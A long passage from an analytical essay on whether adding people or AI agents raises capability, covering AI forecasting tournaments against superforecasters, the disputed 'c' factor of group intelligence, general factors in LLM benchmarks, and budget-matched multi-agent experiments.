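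A further difficulty is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the platform's probability from ten days before their forecasts are due. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with these probabilities. Dominus estimated how much the probabilities help by comparing runs of the same models with and without them, using an index that gives 50 to someone who always answers 50% and 100 to someone with perfect foresight. The models scored only 51.5 without the probabilities and 68.1 with them, which is less than the 70.9 they would have scored by copying them.

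Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with the platforms' probabilities on the day the forecasts were due. This is a hard test because those probabilities reflect ten more days of news than the ones the forecasters saw. Of the 527 sets, 442 were significantly worse than the platforms. After allowing for luck among so many entries, Dominus found none that was demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On the 57 resolved market questions from their round, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the platforms 0.100.

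This suggests that the superforecasters had information that the market price didn't reflect, although 57 questions from one round are not many. In June, the forecasting company Vaticinus Research reached a similar conclusion in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). It estimated that leading models added almost no information to a market price across 25 rounds, and that larger models did no better, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much. Cassi's system may be an exception, since it did about as well as the superforecasters on Dominus's test.

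Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions and only matched the market. It relied heavily on market prices in its written reasoning. Before the September 2025 meeting, at which the Fed cut rates, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market's probability stayed in the low 90s and the AI system's fell below 90%. A few decisions by one institution are limited evidence, but they illustrate that a forecaster can match a good market price without improving on it.

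### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus avoids some of these problems by having AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions in the same season. It combines the forecasts of the ten bots that do best on a separate set of questions, and compares them with the combined forecasts of professionals chosen for their record. The professionals have three days for each question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots get the last hour and a half and can't see the professionals' answers (Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 2026).

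The head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means that the bots gave that outcome roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 57% instead of 70%. A score of zero means that they did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
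|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest direct comparison of professionals and bots. The gap of 0.26 points is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine of ten in the spring.

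The tournaments also give some evidence on how capacity helps. In the spring, Metaculus ran eight models in two versions each, a standard one and one that reasoned for longer, and the longer-reasoning version did better in all eight pairs. The pairs all answered the same questions, so the results aren't independent, but this is still good evidence that thinking for longer helps.

Adding more bots helped much less. Metaculus reports that the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals in the spring, while combinations of two to ten bots scored about −2. Combinations of more than ten did worse, and in the summer all 274 bots together scored −12.08. The formula for averaging explains why adding similar forecasters soon stops helping, but it doesn't by itself explain why the scores fell. They probably fell because the extra bots were weaker and Metaculus gave every bot the same weight.

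It is less clear how much searching for information helped. Eleven bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools or, in one case, no research, but their scores were too close to tell apart. DeepSeek-R1 is an older model, and a better one might have made better use of the search results.

### Is there room above the best people?

In Knight Columbia's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are few real-world tasks on which AI can far outperform people, as it does at chess. On many other tasks, they think, most of the remaining error comes from chance and people are already close to the limit. For example, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They say it is unclear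 how much to allow for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration, which means giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen.

If they are right, forecasting is a task on which extra capacity soon stops helping. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be at the level of the best people. Evolution did not select people for forecasting accuracy. Someone writing in 1980 would have taken professional pundits as the limit, and someone in 2010 would have chosen individual superforecasters, but a better method followed in both cases.

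This is a good reason to doubt confident claims that the limit is near, but it doesn't show that the limit is far away. Past improvements in forecasting came partly from reducing noise, and there is only so much noise to remove. The AI Futures Project itself thinks there may not be much room left for improvement in forecasting, compared with other fields.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that events are already refuting this, because AI systems had overtaken the general public and were closing the gap with superforecasters. But the prediction allows for AI systems that match trained people. The essay also cites protein structures, where people's methods seemed stuck at around 40% accuracy until an AI system reached about 90%. This shows that a plateau in human performance need not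 be a natural limit. However, a protein's structure is largely fixed by its sequence, while the result of next year's election depends partly on things that haven't happened yet.

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the dispute should be settled within two years. If AI systems match the best people and then plateau, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right, but if the systems keep improving at their recent pace, they will soon be well ahead of the best people. The bots gained about one point on the professionals between spring and summer 2026, too little to favour either side (p = 0.784).

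The tournaments may also be too small to detect a real lead. Suppose that every event has a 70% chance given what a superhuman forecaster could find out, and that the professionals always say 60%. The superhuman forecaster gains 15.4 points on the professionals when the event happens and loses 28.8 when it doesn't, for an average lead of 2.2. In the 99-question spring tournament, the margin of error was about 3.6 points. With similar variation, bringing the margin down to 2.2 would take nearly 300 questions. So a tie over 99 questions can't rule out a forecaster who is ten percentage points closer to the truth on every question.

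A trader with a lead like that could make a lot of money by buying contracts for 60 cents that are worth 70. Alexander met a start-up founder who said an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The system may have done this without forecasting better than the best people, because it can check hundreds of small markets a week, which people don't have time to do. The founder did not expect to repeat the gain because the easy money had gone.

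Speed may be AI's clearest advantage in forecasting. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a model can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans to answer another. Reading more sources could lower the minimum error on questions where the relevant facts are public but tedious to find. It would help much less where the outcome depends on decisions that nobody has yet made.

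## The disputed general factor of group ability

The evidence so far compares groups with individuals, but some researchers have compared groups with one another to find out whether a group that is good at one task is usually good at others. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, concluded that it is, and that groups have a general ability, which they called the c factor, much as individuals have general intelligence. Other researchers have disputed this ever since. The implications of such a factor for AI would also be easy to misread without knowing how researchers calculate it.

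### From a table of correlations to a factor

The method comes from intelligence testing. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number for each person, called general intelligence or g.

Woolley and colleagues applied the same method to groups. In their first experiment, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. Five of their tasks had these correlations, where 1 means that the scores on two tasks rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 means that they are unrelated:

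| | Brainstorming | Visual puzzles | Moral judgements | Shopping plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 0.30 | | | |
| Moral judgements | 0.12 | 0.27 | | |
| Shopping plan | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.18 | |
| Typing | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

All ten correlations are positive, and they average 0.28. Factor analysis is a way to test whether a single hidden quantity, c, could produce them all. In a one-factor model, each group has a certain amount of c, and its score on each task depends partly on c and partly on things that matter only for that task. The correlation between a task and c is the task's "loading". If the model is right, the correlation between two tasks should equal the product of their loadings.

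*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) lists the loadings as 0.73 for visual puzzles, 0.69 for typing, 0.57 for the shopping plan, 0.36 for moral judgements and 0.32 for brainstorming. Multiplying these five loadings in pairs reproduces the ten correlations in the table quite well. The product is 0.50 for puzzles and typing and 0.12 for brainstorming and moral judgements, and both match. The largest error is for brainstorming and typing, where the product is 0.22 and the actual correlation is 0.13.

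A task's squared loading is the share of the variation in its scores that c accounts for. That share is 53% for the puzzles, but only 13% for the moral judgements and 10% for brainstorming. The average over the five tasks is 31%.

The figure that people usually quote is higher. Woolley and colleagues reported that the first factor accounted for 43% of the variance, against 18% for the next. To get this figure, a researcher puts all the tasks on the same scale, finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between groups, and calculates its share of the total variation. If every pair among k tasks had the same correlation r, the share would be

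(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

With five tasks and an average correlation of 0.28, this gives 42%, so the 43% is mostly another way of stating the average correlation. Five unrelated tasks would each account for 20%, and by the researchers' own test a factor needed about 28% to stand out from chance, so the 43% should be compared with those figures rather than with zero. The share also depends on the number of tasks. Ten tasks with the same average correlation would give 35%.

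Forty groups is also a small sample. If two tasks were unrelated, a sample of that size would still show a correlation above 0.2 or below -0.2 about one time in five.

### What the first experiments found

If c is a real ability, it should predict how a group will do on a task that was not used to calculate it. At the end of the session, each group in the first experiment played draughts against a computer. The groups' c scores had a correlation of 0.52 with their results, compared with 0.18 for the average intelligence of a group's members and 0.13 for the intelligence of its most intelligent member.

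A second experiment with 152 groups of two to five people brought the total to 699 people. The first factor accounted for 44% of the variance and the next for 20%. This time the final task was to design a building under constraints. Among 63 people who did the design task alone, intelligence predicted performance (r = 0.33). Among groups, c predicted performance, but the correlation with members' average intelligence (r = 0.18) was not statistically significant.

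Woolley and colleagues then looked for what makes a group's c high. Across both experiments, c had a correlation of 0.15 with the members' average intelligence, 0.19 with the intelligence of the cleverest member, and 0.26 with the members' average social sensitivity. They measured social sensitivity with a test in which people judge what someone is thinking or feeling from a picture of their eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower c, and groups with more women had higher c, largely because women scored better on the eyes test.

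The correlations are too close to show that a group needs tactful members rather than clever ones. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in c, and correlations of 0.15 and 0.19 account for 2% and 4%. Random assignment also makes the effect of intelligence harder to detect among groups than among individuals, because the average intelligence of three randomly chosen people varies only 58% as much as individual intelligence.

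### The factor that did not appear online

Barlow and Dennis (2016), in *Not As Smart As We Think*, looked for the c factor in groups that communicated by text. They had 86 groups of three to five people use Gmail chat to work on four tasks: brainstorming, choosing among options, negotiating, and a task that combined all three. The average correlation between tasks was −0.05, and no general factor appeared in any combination of them, according to their summary in LSE Business Review, *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017).

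The tasks themselves could produce a general factor. When 91 people did the same four tasks alone, a general factor emerged that correlated at 0.32 with a standard intelligence test. Barlow and Dennis concluded that c is an ability to work well face to face, which groups lose when they can't see one another.

Other results count against that explanation. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014) found the factor both in 32 groups that met face to face, where it accounted for 49% of the variance, and in 36 that used only text chat, where it accounted for 41%. The difference may lie in the tasks instead. Barlow and Dennis's combined task was meant to draw on the same skills as the other three, but its correlations with them were only 0.02, 0.01 and 0.15. Rowe and colleagues point out that there is little evidence that these tasks measure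 ability at all.

### Intelligence or effort

Groups' scores on different tasks might also correlate for reasons that don't require an ability of the group as a whole. The simplest explanation is that clever people do well at most tasks, so groups of clever people do too.

Bates and Gupta (2017) tested this in three studies with 312 people. Members' individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences in group scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9. Woolley and colleagues reported 0.15. Different tasks may explain part of this gap. Bates and Gupta's groups did tasks from intelligence tests, such as filling in missing letters, and the correlations between their tasks were among the strongest in this literature. These problems have checkable answers, so a group can adopt whatever its cleverest member finds. Woolley and colleagues' groups also had to type quickly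 together and agree on moral questions, where one clever member helps less.

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined data from six published samples and argued that the general factor explains little of the variance on many of the tasks, as the low loadings for brainstorming and moral judgements illustrate. They also thought that some groups had barely tried, which might have inflated the correlations between tasks.

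Low effort by a few groups could make scores on different tasks correlate. Suppose that groups' abilities on different tasks are unrelated, but one group in ten doesn't try and scores two standard deviations lower on everything. Any two tasks will then have a correlation of about 0.26, nearly the 0.28 that Woolley and colleagues found. This doesn't show that low effort caused their result, and in the original experiments a group's motivation did not predict its c.

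In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018), Woolley, Kim and Malone replied that Crede and Howardson had misinterpreted the loadings, and that the data did not support the idea that effort or members' abilities had inflated the correlations. They agreed that the measures needed improvement and that researchers still had to work out where the factor applies and what causes it.

### Pooling the studies

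Rowe and colleagues gathered the studies published or circulated up to November 2019, which covered 19 samples and 1,359 groups. The original team produced 12 of the samples. All of that team's attempts to reproduce the c factor succeeded, while all the independent attempts failed completely or in part.

The replications described as failures had quite different results. Barlow and Dennis found no factor. Bates and Gupta found first factors that explained 40% to 50% of the variance, as much as in the original study, but attributed them to the members' intelligence. In the 12 samples with published correlations, 163 of the 171 correlations between tasks were positive. So it is fairly safe to say that groups that do well on one of these tasks tend to do well on others. Most of the evidence that this is due to something other than their members' ability comes from one team.

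The test of prediction has the same weakness. Across eight samples with 857 groups in total, c had an average correlation of 0.26 with a later task (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40). All but one of these samples came from the original team, and the remaining one, from Rowe's thesis, had a correlation of 0.10. The correlations ranged from −0.15 for how much video-game teams learned over six months to 0.58 for how quickly groups learned to coordinate in an economic game, a wide spread for a factor that is supposed to apply to tasks in general.

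The c factor seems to predict performance on later tasks better than members' average intelligence, which had a correlation of only 0.06 with it in the samples that measured intelligence. But that correlation is unusually low. Rowe and colleagues cite three earlier meta-analyses of group performance in which members' average intelligence had a correlation of 0.28, about the same as c's correlation in these studies. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

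*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) is the largest analysis in favour of c. It combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor, which also predicted performance on other tasks. How the groups worked together predicted c best. According to a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, this was about twice as important as the members' individual skill.

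This analysis has far more data than any single experiment, but it doesn't settle the disagreement between teams. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, note that it used only the team's own 22 studies, about half of them unpublished, and left out other researchers' studies, most of which had reached different conclusions. Studies that use similar tests and procedures can share a bias, as a crowd's guesses can.

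If Riedl and colleagues are right about the importance of working well together, process loss can vary a lot between groups of equal size and similar ability. The average group's gain on a task would then be an even rougher guide to what added capacity could do.

### How general is it?

To find out which tasks the factor covers, Graf, Gimpel and Barlow pooled correlations from 13 studies of 745 teams in *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams* (2019). They sorted the tasks into five types, including generating ideas, solving problems with correct answers, and resolving conflicts of interest. The average correlation between types was 0.001, and the first factor accounted for only 17% of the variance. They concluded that there were three separate factors, for creativity, conflict resolution and the execution of tasks.

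This is hard to reconcile with the count of 163 positive correlations out of 171, because both analyses drew on nearly the same experiments. Graf and colleagues adjusted their figures for whether teams had worked in person or online, which may have lowered the averages. Their three factors should probably carry less weight than the simple count.

A later review by the same research group, Graf-Drasch and colleagues (2022), is the one Hu and colleagues cite as finding a general ability only for well-structured tasks. Performance on one ill-structured task didn't carry over to another. Gimpel, Lahmer and colleagues (2023) explain in *Digital Facilitation of Group Work to Gain Predictable Performance* that a well-structured task has a solution that can be shown to be correct, while an ill-structured one has many acceptable solutions or none that anyone can show to be right. This is close to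 Laughlin's distinction between checkable and judgemental tasks.

Gimpel and colleagues also distinguish tasks in which people mostly work separately from those in which they mostly have to coordinate. Copying out a text is well-structured and needs little coordination, because the group's output is the sum of what its members type, whereas moral reasoning is ill-structured and needs a lot. Gimpel and colleagues report that every study that found a c factor had relied heavily on tasks like copying text. If so, the factor may be general mainly across tasks in which group performance reflects individual ability.

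Measurement error may also explain the weaker correlations. Moral arguments and advertisements are hard to score consistently, and random scoring errors make correlations smaller. Suppose two abilities have a true correlation of 0.5. If real differences account for 80% of the variation in scores on both tasks, the observed correlation will be 0.4. If they account for only 40%, it will be 0.2. A general ability could therefore apply equally to well-structured and ill-structured tasks and still be harder to detect on the ill-structured ones.

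Rowe and colleagues (2024) tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the data better than one. They related the factors to the old distinction between fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, and crystallised intelligence, or learned knowledge. But 29 groups are very few for choosing between models, and two of the five group tests were vocabulary tests, whose scores would probably correlate in any sample.

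In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalyzed the 22 studies that Riedl and colleagues had used. They found a general factor with three factors below it, for collective memory, attention and reasoning. The model fitted especially well for established groups, whose members had had time to learn to work together. Psychologists describe individual intelligence similarly, with general ability above broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge.

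The two sides are closer than they were in 2010. The original team now accepts that group ability has several parts, and its critics accept that performance carries over between some tasks. They still disagree about how much of this carryover comes from the members' individual intelligence, and how far it extends beyond problems with clear answers.

### A general factor does not show which tasks gain

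Evidence about the c factor doesn't show where groups have the largest advantage over individuals, because a c factor means only that groups that beat other groups at one task tend to beat them at others. The argument from groups to AI depends on how much better a group does than a person. The review *Collective intelligence in teams* treats the two questions as separate lines of research, one on the c factor and one on "synergy".

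Suppose four teams of five people do two tasks. They stuff envelopes, with each member working separately, and write an advertising slogan, which a panel rates out of ten. Each member also does both tasks alone.

| Team | Envelopes an hour, one member | Envelopes an hour, team | Slogan rating, one member | Slogan rating, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 500 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 120 | 600 | 6 | 6 |
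| C | 140 | 700 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 160 | 800 | 8 | 8 |

The teams' scores on the two tasks have a correlation of exactly 1, so a single factor accounts for all the variance, and a researcher could predict any team's slogan rating from its envelope-stuffing score. Yet the teams do five times as well as one person at stuffing envelopes and no better at writing slogans.

A correlation does not depend on averages or units. To calculate it, we subtract each task's average from its scores and divide by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the envelope scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, therefore does not change their correlation with scores on another task. The gain from adding people is a change of this kind, so the calculation removes it before factor analysis begins.

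Large gains don't imply a general factor either. Suppose the same teams also address envelopes, again five times as fast as one person, but teams A to D address 700, 500, 800 and 600 an hour. The correlation between addressing and stuffing is then zero, although the teams have a fivefold gain on both tasks.

A study that mixes groups of different sizes could contain some information about gains. If researchers analyze pairs and groups of five together, the larger groups will score higher on every task that benefits from extra people, so scores on those tasks will be correlated. But the correlations wouldn't show how large the gains were, and researchers usually want to remove the effect of size rather than study it. Woolley and colleagues, for example, controlled for group size when they used c to predict performance on the design task.

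### General factors in AI benchmark scores

The same distinction applies to AI systems. Their scores on different tests are strongly correlated, which might suggest that all their abilities improve together and so will become superhuman together.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into a single index of capability. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) analyzes the underlying scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and nearly every benchmark contributed to it by a similar amount. The second component was much smaller and barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at multi-step computer tasks and comparatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness".

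Other researchers have found even stronger general factors:

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance in first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI (2025) | Various | Benchmarks from 2023 on | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
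| *AGC-Bench* (2026) | 83 | 6 kinds of creative task | 81.5% |

*AGC-Bench* also calls its factor "c", but there it stands for creativity and has nothing to do with groups. The factor remained after the researchers removed the part of the scores that could be predicted from models' performance on letter-string analogies, which they took as evidence that it isn't just general reasoning. But a single reasoning test measures general capability only roughly, so removing its effect probably leaves much of that capability in the scores.

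For comparison, Woolley and colleagues estimate that the first factor in human intelligence tests usually accounts for 30% to 50% of the variance, and Krakauer estimates 40% to 60%. AI systems appear to have a more general intelligence than people do. But developers released the models in these studies over several years, and later ones are better at almost everything, so the models differ from a group of people who take a test in the same year.

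Suppose scores on two otherwise unrelated benchmarks both rise by ten points a year. At any given time, models' scores have a standard deviation of five points on each benchmark, and a model that is good for its time on one is no more likely to be good on the other. The correlation between the benchmarks will be 0.89 among models released evenly over five years, but only 0.25 among models released in a single year. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks and warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will show higher correlations.

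Krakauer tried to separate two periods of model development. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, when companies improved their models mainly by making them larger. It accounted for 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when companies had begun to train models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that models were starting to specialise, with some better at deep search and others at broad recall.

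Four models are too few to show this, as Krakauer acknowledges. The scores of four models can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variance. Some of the benchmarks were also nearly solved by then. When every model scores close to full marks, the remaining differences are mostly noise, so the correlations between benchmarks fall even if the underlying abilities are still correlated.

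The number of factors also depends on the choice of tests and models. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 analyses of language models, one that found a single general factor and another that found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

### One ability or many investments?

Epoch AI proposes two explanations for the general factor, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability raises performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate and must be developed individually, but scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and companies pay to develop each ability. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases.

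The Claudiness component is slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models from that time were not also exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI thinks that companies' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, although companies might spend this money even if each kind of training also helped with other tasks. It proposes testing models on something unusual that wasn't in their training, but outsiders don't know what that training included.

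This matters for the argument from human groups, which depends on extra capacity having effects of its own. If the contingent explanation is mostly right, AI's strengths will depend heavily on where companies invest, as the grading explanation for uneven capabilities also implies. If the deep explanation is right, extra capacity should help with a wide range of tasks, including tasks nobody trained for. But it could help with some much more than others, as the teams' common ability did with envelopes and slogans.

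The Epoch AI page on its capabilities index illustrates this with real benchmarks. For each one, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that shows the expected score of a model with a given index value, and some curves are steeper than others. Suppose a model with an index of 150 scores 50% on two benchmarks, and ten more points on the index would raise its score to 73% on one and 55% on the other. If every model followed the curves exactly, both benchmarks would rank the models in the same order. A researcher who looked only at rank correlations would conclude that the benchmarks measure the same thing, even though the same increase in the index adds 23 points on one and 5 on the other.

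These curves are closer to what the argument needs than a general factor is, because they show how performance changes as models improve. They aren't a capability profile, though. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard tends to have a steep curve, since a small improvement takes models from failing most of them to passing most of them, while one whose questions range from easy to very hard tends to have a shallow curve. The slopes therefore depend partly on test design, and they don't show how the models' scores compare with people's.

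## Adding copies of an AI system, task by task

A steep benchmark curve shows that stronger models do much better on a task, but it doesn't show whether running more copies of one model would help. Researchers can test this directly, and more cleanly than psychologists can with people. The copies start out identical, they carry over no memory from the previous experiment, and the researcher can count exactly how much computation they use.

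### Combining agents and matching budgets

An AI agent is a model that works on a task in steps. It might search the web or run a program, look at the result and then decide what to do next. Researchers commonly combine agents in four ways:

- In a vote, the agents work separately and the most common answer wins.
- In a debate, the agents read one another's answers and reasons, and can change their own over several rounds.
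- With a coordinator, one agent divides up the task, gives the parts to other agents and combines what they send back.
- With a shared board, the agents post messages for all to read, and each decides what to do next.

All of these use more computation than a single agent does. Suppose one agent has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, while four agents that debate for two rounds are right 72% of the time. But the four may write as much text as nine agents working alone, and a majority vote of nine independent agents would be right 73% of the time. A fair test therefore gives both methods the same amount of computation.

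*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds a test on this principle. It divides the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that a group writes by the number that one agent writes when working alone. If one agent writes 10,000 tokens and the group writes 88,000, the group's budget is 8.8 agents. The test then checks whether the group beats a single agent, the majority vote of 8.8 independent agents, and their pass@n, the probability that at least one of them is right.

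Pass@n is the hardest of these to beat. Suppose n agents answer a question independently, each with probability p of being right, and some rule picks one of the answers. The pick can be right only if at least one answer is right, so the rule can't be right more often than 1 − (1 − p)^n. Averaging this limit over all the questions gives pass@n. The limit holds however the rule chooses, whether by votes, confidence ratings or a judge who reads every agent's reasoning. A group that beats pass@n must therefore have found right answers by exchanging information.

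This is the Lorge and Solomon formula, applied to each question separately. It gives the performance of a group that always recognises a right answer, which is realistic only when answers can be checked. For example, FATE-M, one of the benchmarks that He and colleagues used, consists of algebra theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. One correct proof among sixteen attempts is enough because the computer can identify it, whereas one right answer among sixteen to a multiple-choice science question will be outvoted.

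The formula also implies that if each agent has only a 2% chance of answering a question correctly, pass@n can't exceed 2n%, so ten agents stay below 20%. Groups have the most to gain from exchanging information on questions like these, where separate attempts nearly always fail.

### When every agent sees the same question

He and colleagues tested three existing methods on six benchmarks in which every agent could see the whole task. The methods were a debate, a shared board with a queue of subtasks, and a coordinator that created and directed other agents. The agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, questions about long documents, web research and software repairs.

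None of the methods reliably beat a majority vote with the same budget on any benchmark. The best results, on the science questions, were about two percentage points ahead of the vote, within the margin of error. On software repairs, debate was 17 points behind the vote, the coordinator 36 and the shared board 51. The largest gaps probably overstate the methods' weakness, because He and colleagues had to adapt them to a common test setup. In the coordinator and shared-board versions, an agent that stopped before recording an answer contributed nothing.

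A larger model gave similar results. Four agents running on Qwen3.8-27B, which has three times as many parameters, answered 90% of the science questions correctly after a debate and 91% with a shared board. Neither result was reliably better than one agent's, and pass@n was about 95%.

Messages helped little here because every agent already had all the evidence. Agreement could also lead the group to a wrong answer, as when several confident agents outvoted the only one with the right answer.

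However, at least one of the agents often had the right answer. When a 27B model reviewed the answers of up to sixteen 9B agents and chose one, it beat the vote by 4 to 13 points on all four benchmarks where He and colleagues tried it. When the reviewer was another copy of the 9B model, it reliably beat the vote only on web research. One of Laughlin's conditions for a checkable answer is that group members understand enough to recognise it. These results suggest that this condition applies to AI agents too, and that a better model may be able to check answers that the agents cannot.

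### When each agent has only some of the facts

Adding agents did much more when the agents had different information. HiddenBench is a set of 65 hidden-profile decisions for AI agents, each with three options. The facts that every agent sees favour a wrong option, and the agents can find the right one only by pooling their private facts. He and colleagues gave these decisions to groups of four Qwen3.8-27B agents:

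| How the agents communicated | Accuracy | Budget, in independent agents | Lead over pass@n, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared board | 37% | 8.6 | −33 |
| Debate, two rounds | 69% | 8.8 | −2 |
| Debate, three rounds, with a hint that the facts are split | 84% | 11.1 | +11 |
| Everyone's facts on a shared record, with comments | 88% | 7.9 | +19 |
| Forwarding facts only | 96% | 6.2 | +31 |

In the last version, an agent could pass on only its own private facts, word for word, and the software rejected anything else. In the debates, agents mostly sent conclusions drawn from partial facts, and the agents reading them adopted the conclusions without learning the facts. Comments in the shared record had a similar effect, since an argument could mislead even an agent that had every fact in front of it. People usually fail at hidden profiles differently, by returning to facts everyone already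 has.

The 31-point lead overstates the advantage of using a group. Each of the independent agents behind pass@n had only a quarter of the private facts, so most of them chose the wrong option that the shared facts favoured. He and colleagues also tested one agent with every fact and the same budget as the group, and it was right 94.2% of the time, compared with 95.9% for the group. Forwarding facts therefore let the four agents recover the information that the experimenters had split between them, with fairly little overhead. This gives little reason to think that four agents reason better than one, and an operator who can show everything to one model has little use for the group.

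Some tasks require more reading than one agent can do. In DocSweep, another benchmark by He and colleagues, the answer to each question depends on facts scattered over several documents, and each agent may take only twelve actions, too few to open all the relevant ones. Agents that organised themselves answered 20% of the questions, compared with a pass@n of about 17%, because they kept opening the same documents. When the researchers told three agents to read different documents and a fourth to combine the findings, the group answered 93%. With a prompt that the model had written for its own group, it answered 86%.

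He and colleagues kept only questions that one agent with twelve actions nearly always failed, but that a reader who opened every relevant document could answer. So the experiment shows how much additional reading helps, and how much of it a group wastes if nobody divides up the work. It doesn't show that four readers are better than one reader with four times as many actions.

Organising a group also takes computation. In a variant of HiddenBench, each agent could read one message but could give that allowance to another agent. In about a third of the runs, the Qwen3.8-27B agents passed their allowances to one member, who read everything and answered for the group. Allowing these transfers raised accuracy from 50% to 68%. But the groups used as much computation as 21 independent agents, and used about two thirds of it for waiting and negotiating. When the researchers chose the reader in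 advance, accuracy was 86% with about half the computation.

### Divisible and sequential tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of tasks, though with less precise baselines. It reports results for 260 configurations, in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worked on six benchmarks as single agents or in four kinds of group. In the simplest kind, the agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. The other three used a debate, a coordinator, or a coordinator plus direct messages between agents.

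| Benchmark | Success rate of one agent | Relative change with several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repairs | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

Adding agents changed performance by an average of −0.3%, but the gains and losses depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed news about regulation and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. This raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. Crafting an object in Minecraft means looking up the recipe, placing the materials and pressing a button, and each step depends on the one before. With three agents, the coordinator had one look up the recipe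 and another check an inventory that all of them could already see, so only one did necessary work. The messages between them used computation that a single agent would have spent on the task.

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This fits 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repairs and command-line tasks. The pattern is partly arithmetic, since in relative terms a success rate of 35% can rise by at most 186%, while a rate of 57% can rise by at most 75%. But debating agents beat a single agent at office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and groups gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded 34% of the time.

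The statistical support for the threshold is also weaker than it first appears. It comes from an estimate that adding agents helps less when a single agent does well. This estimate was significant (p = 0.004) until the researchers accounted for having only six benchmarks. The effect of the single agent's success rate remained clearly significant, but it shows only that groups do better on tasks where one agent does better.

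Kim and colleagues also report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a coordinator. The researchers derived these figures from records of the agents' activity, as estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Separate agents failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%, so errors in the ordinary sense grew by a factor of about 1.2. In the statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance.

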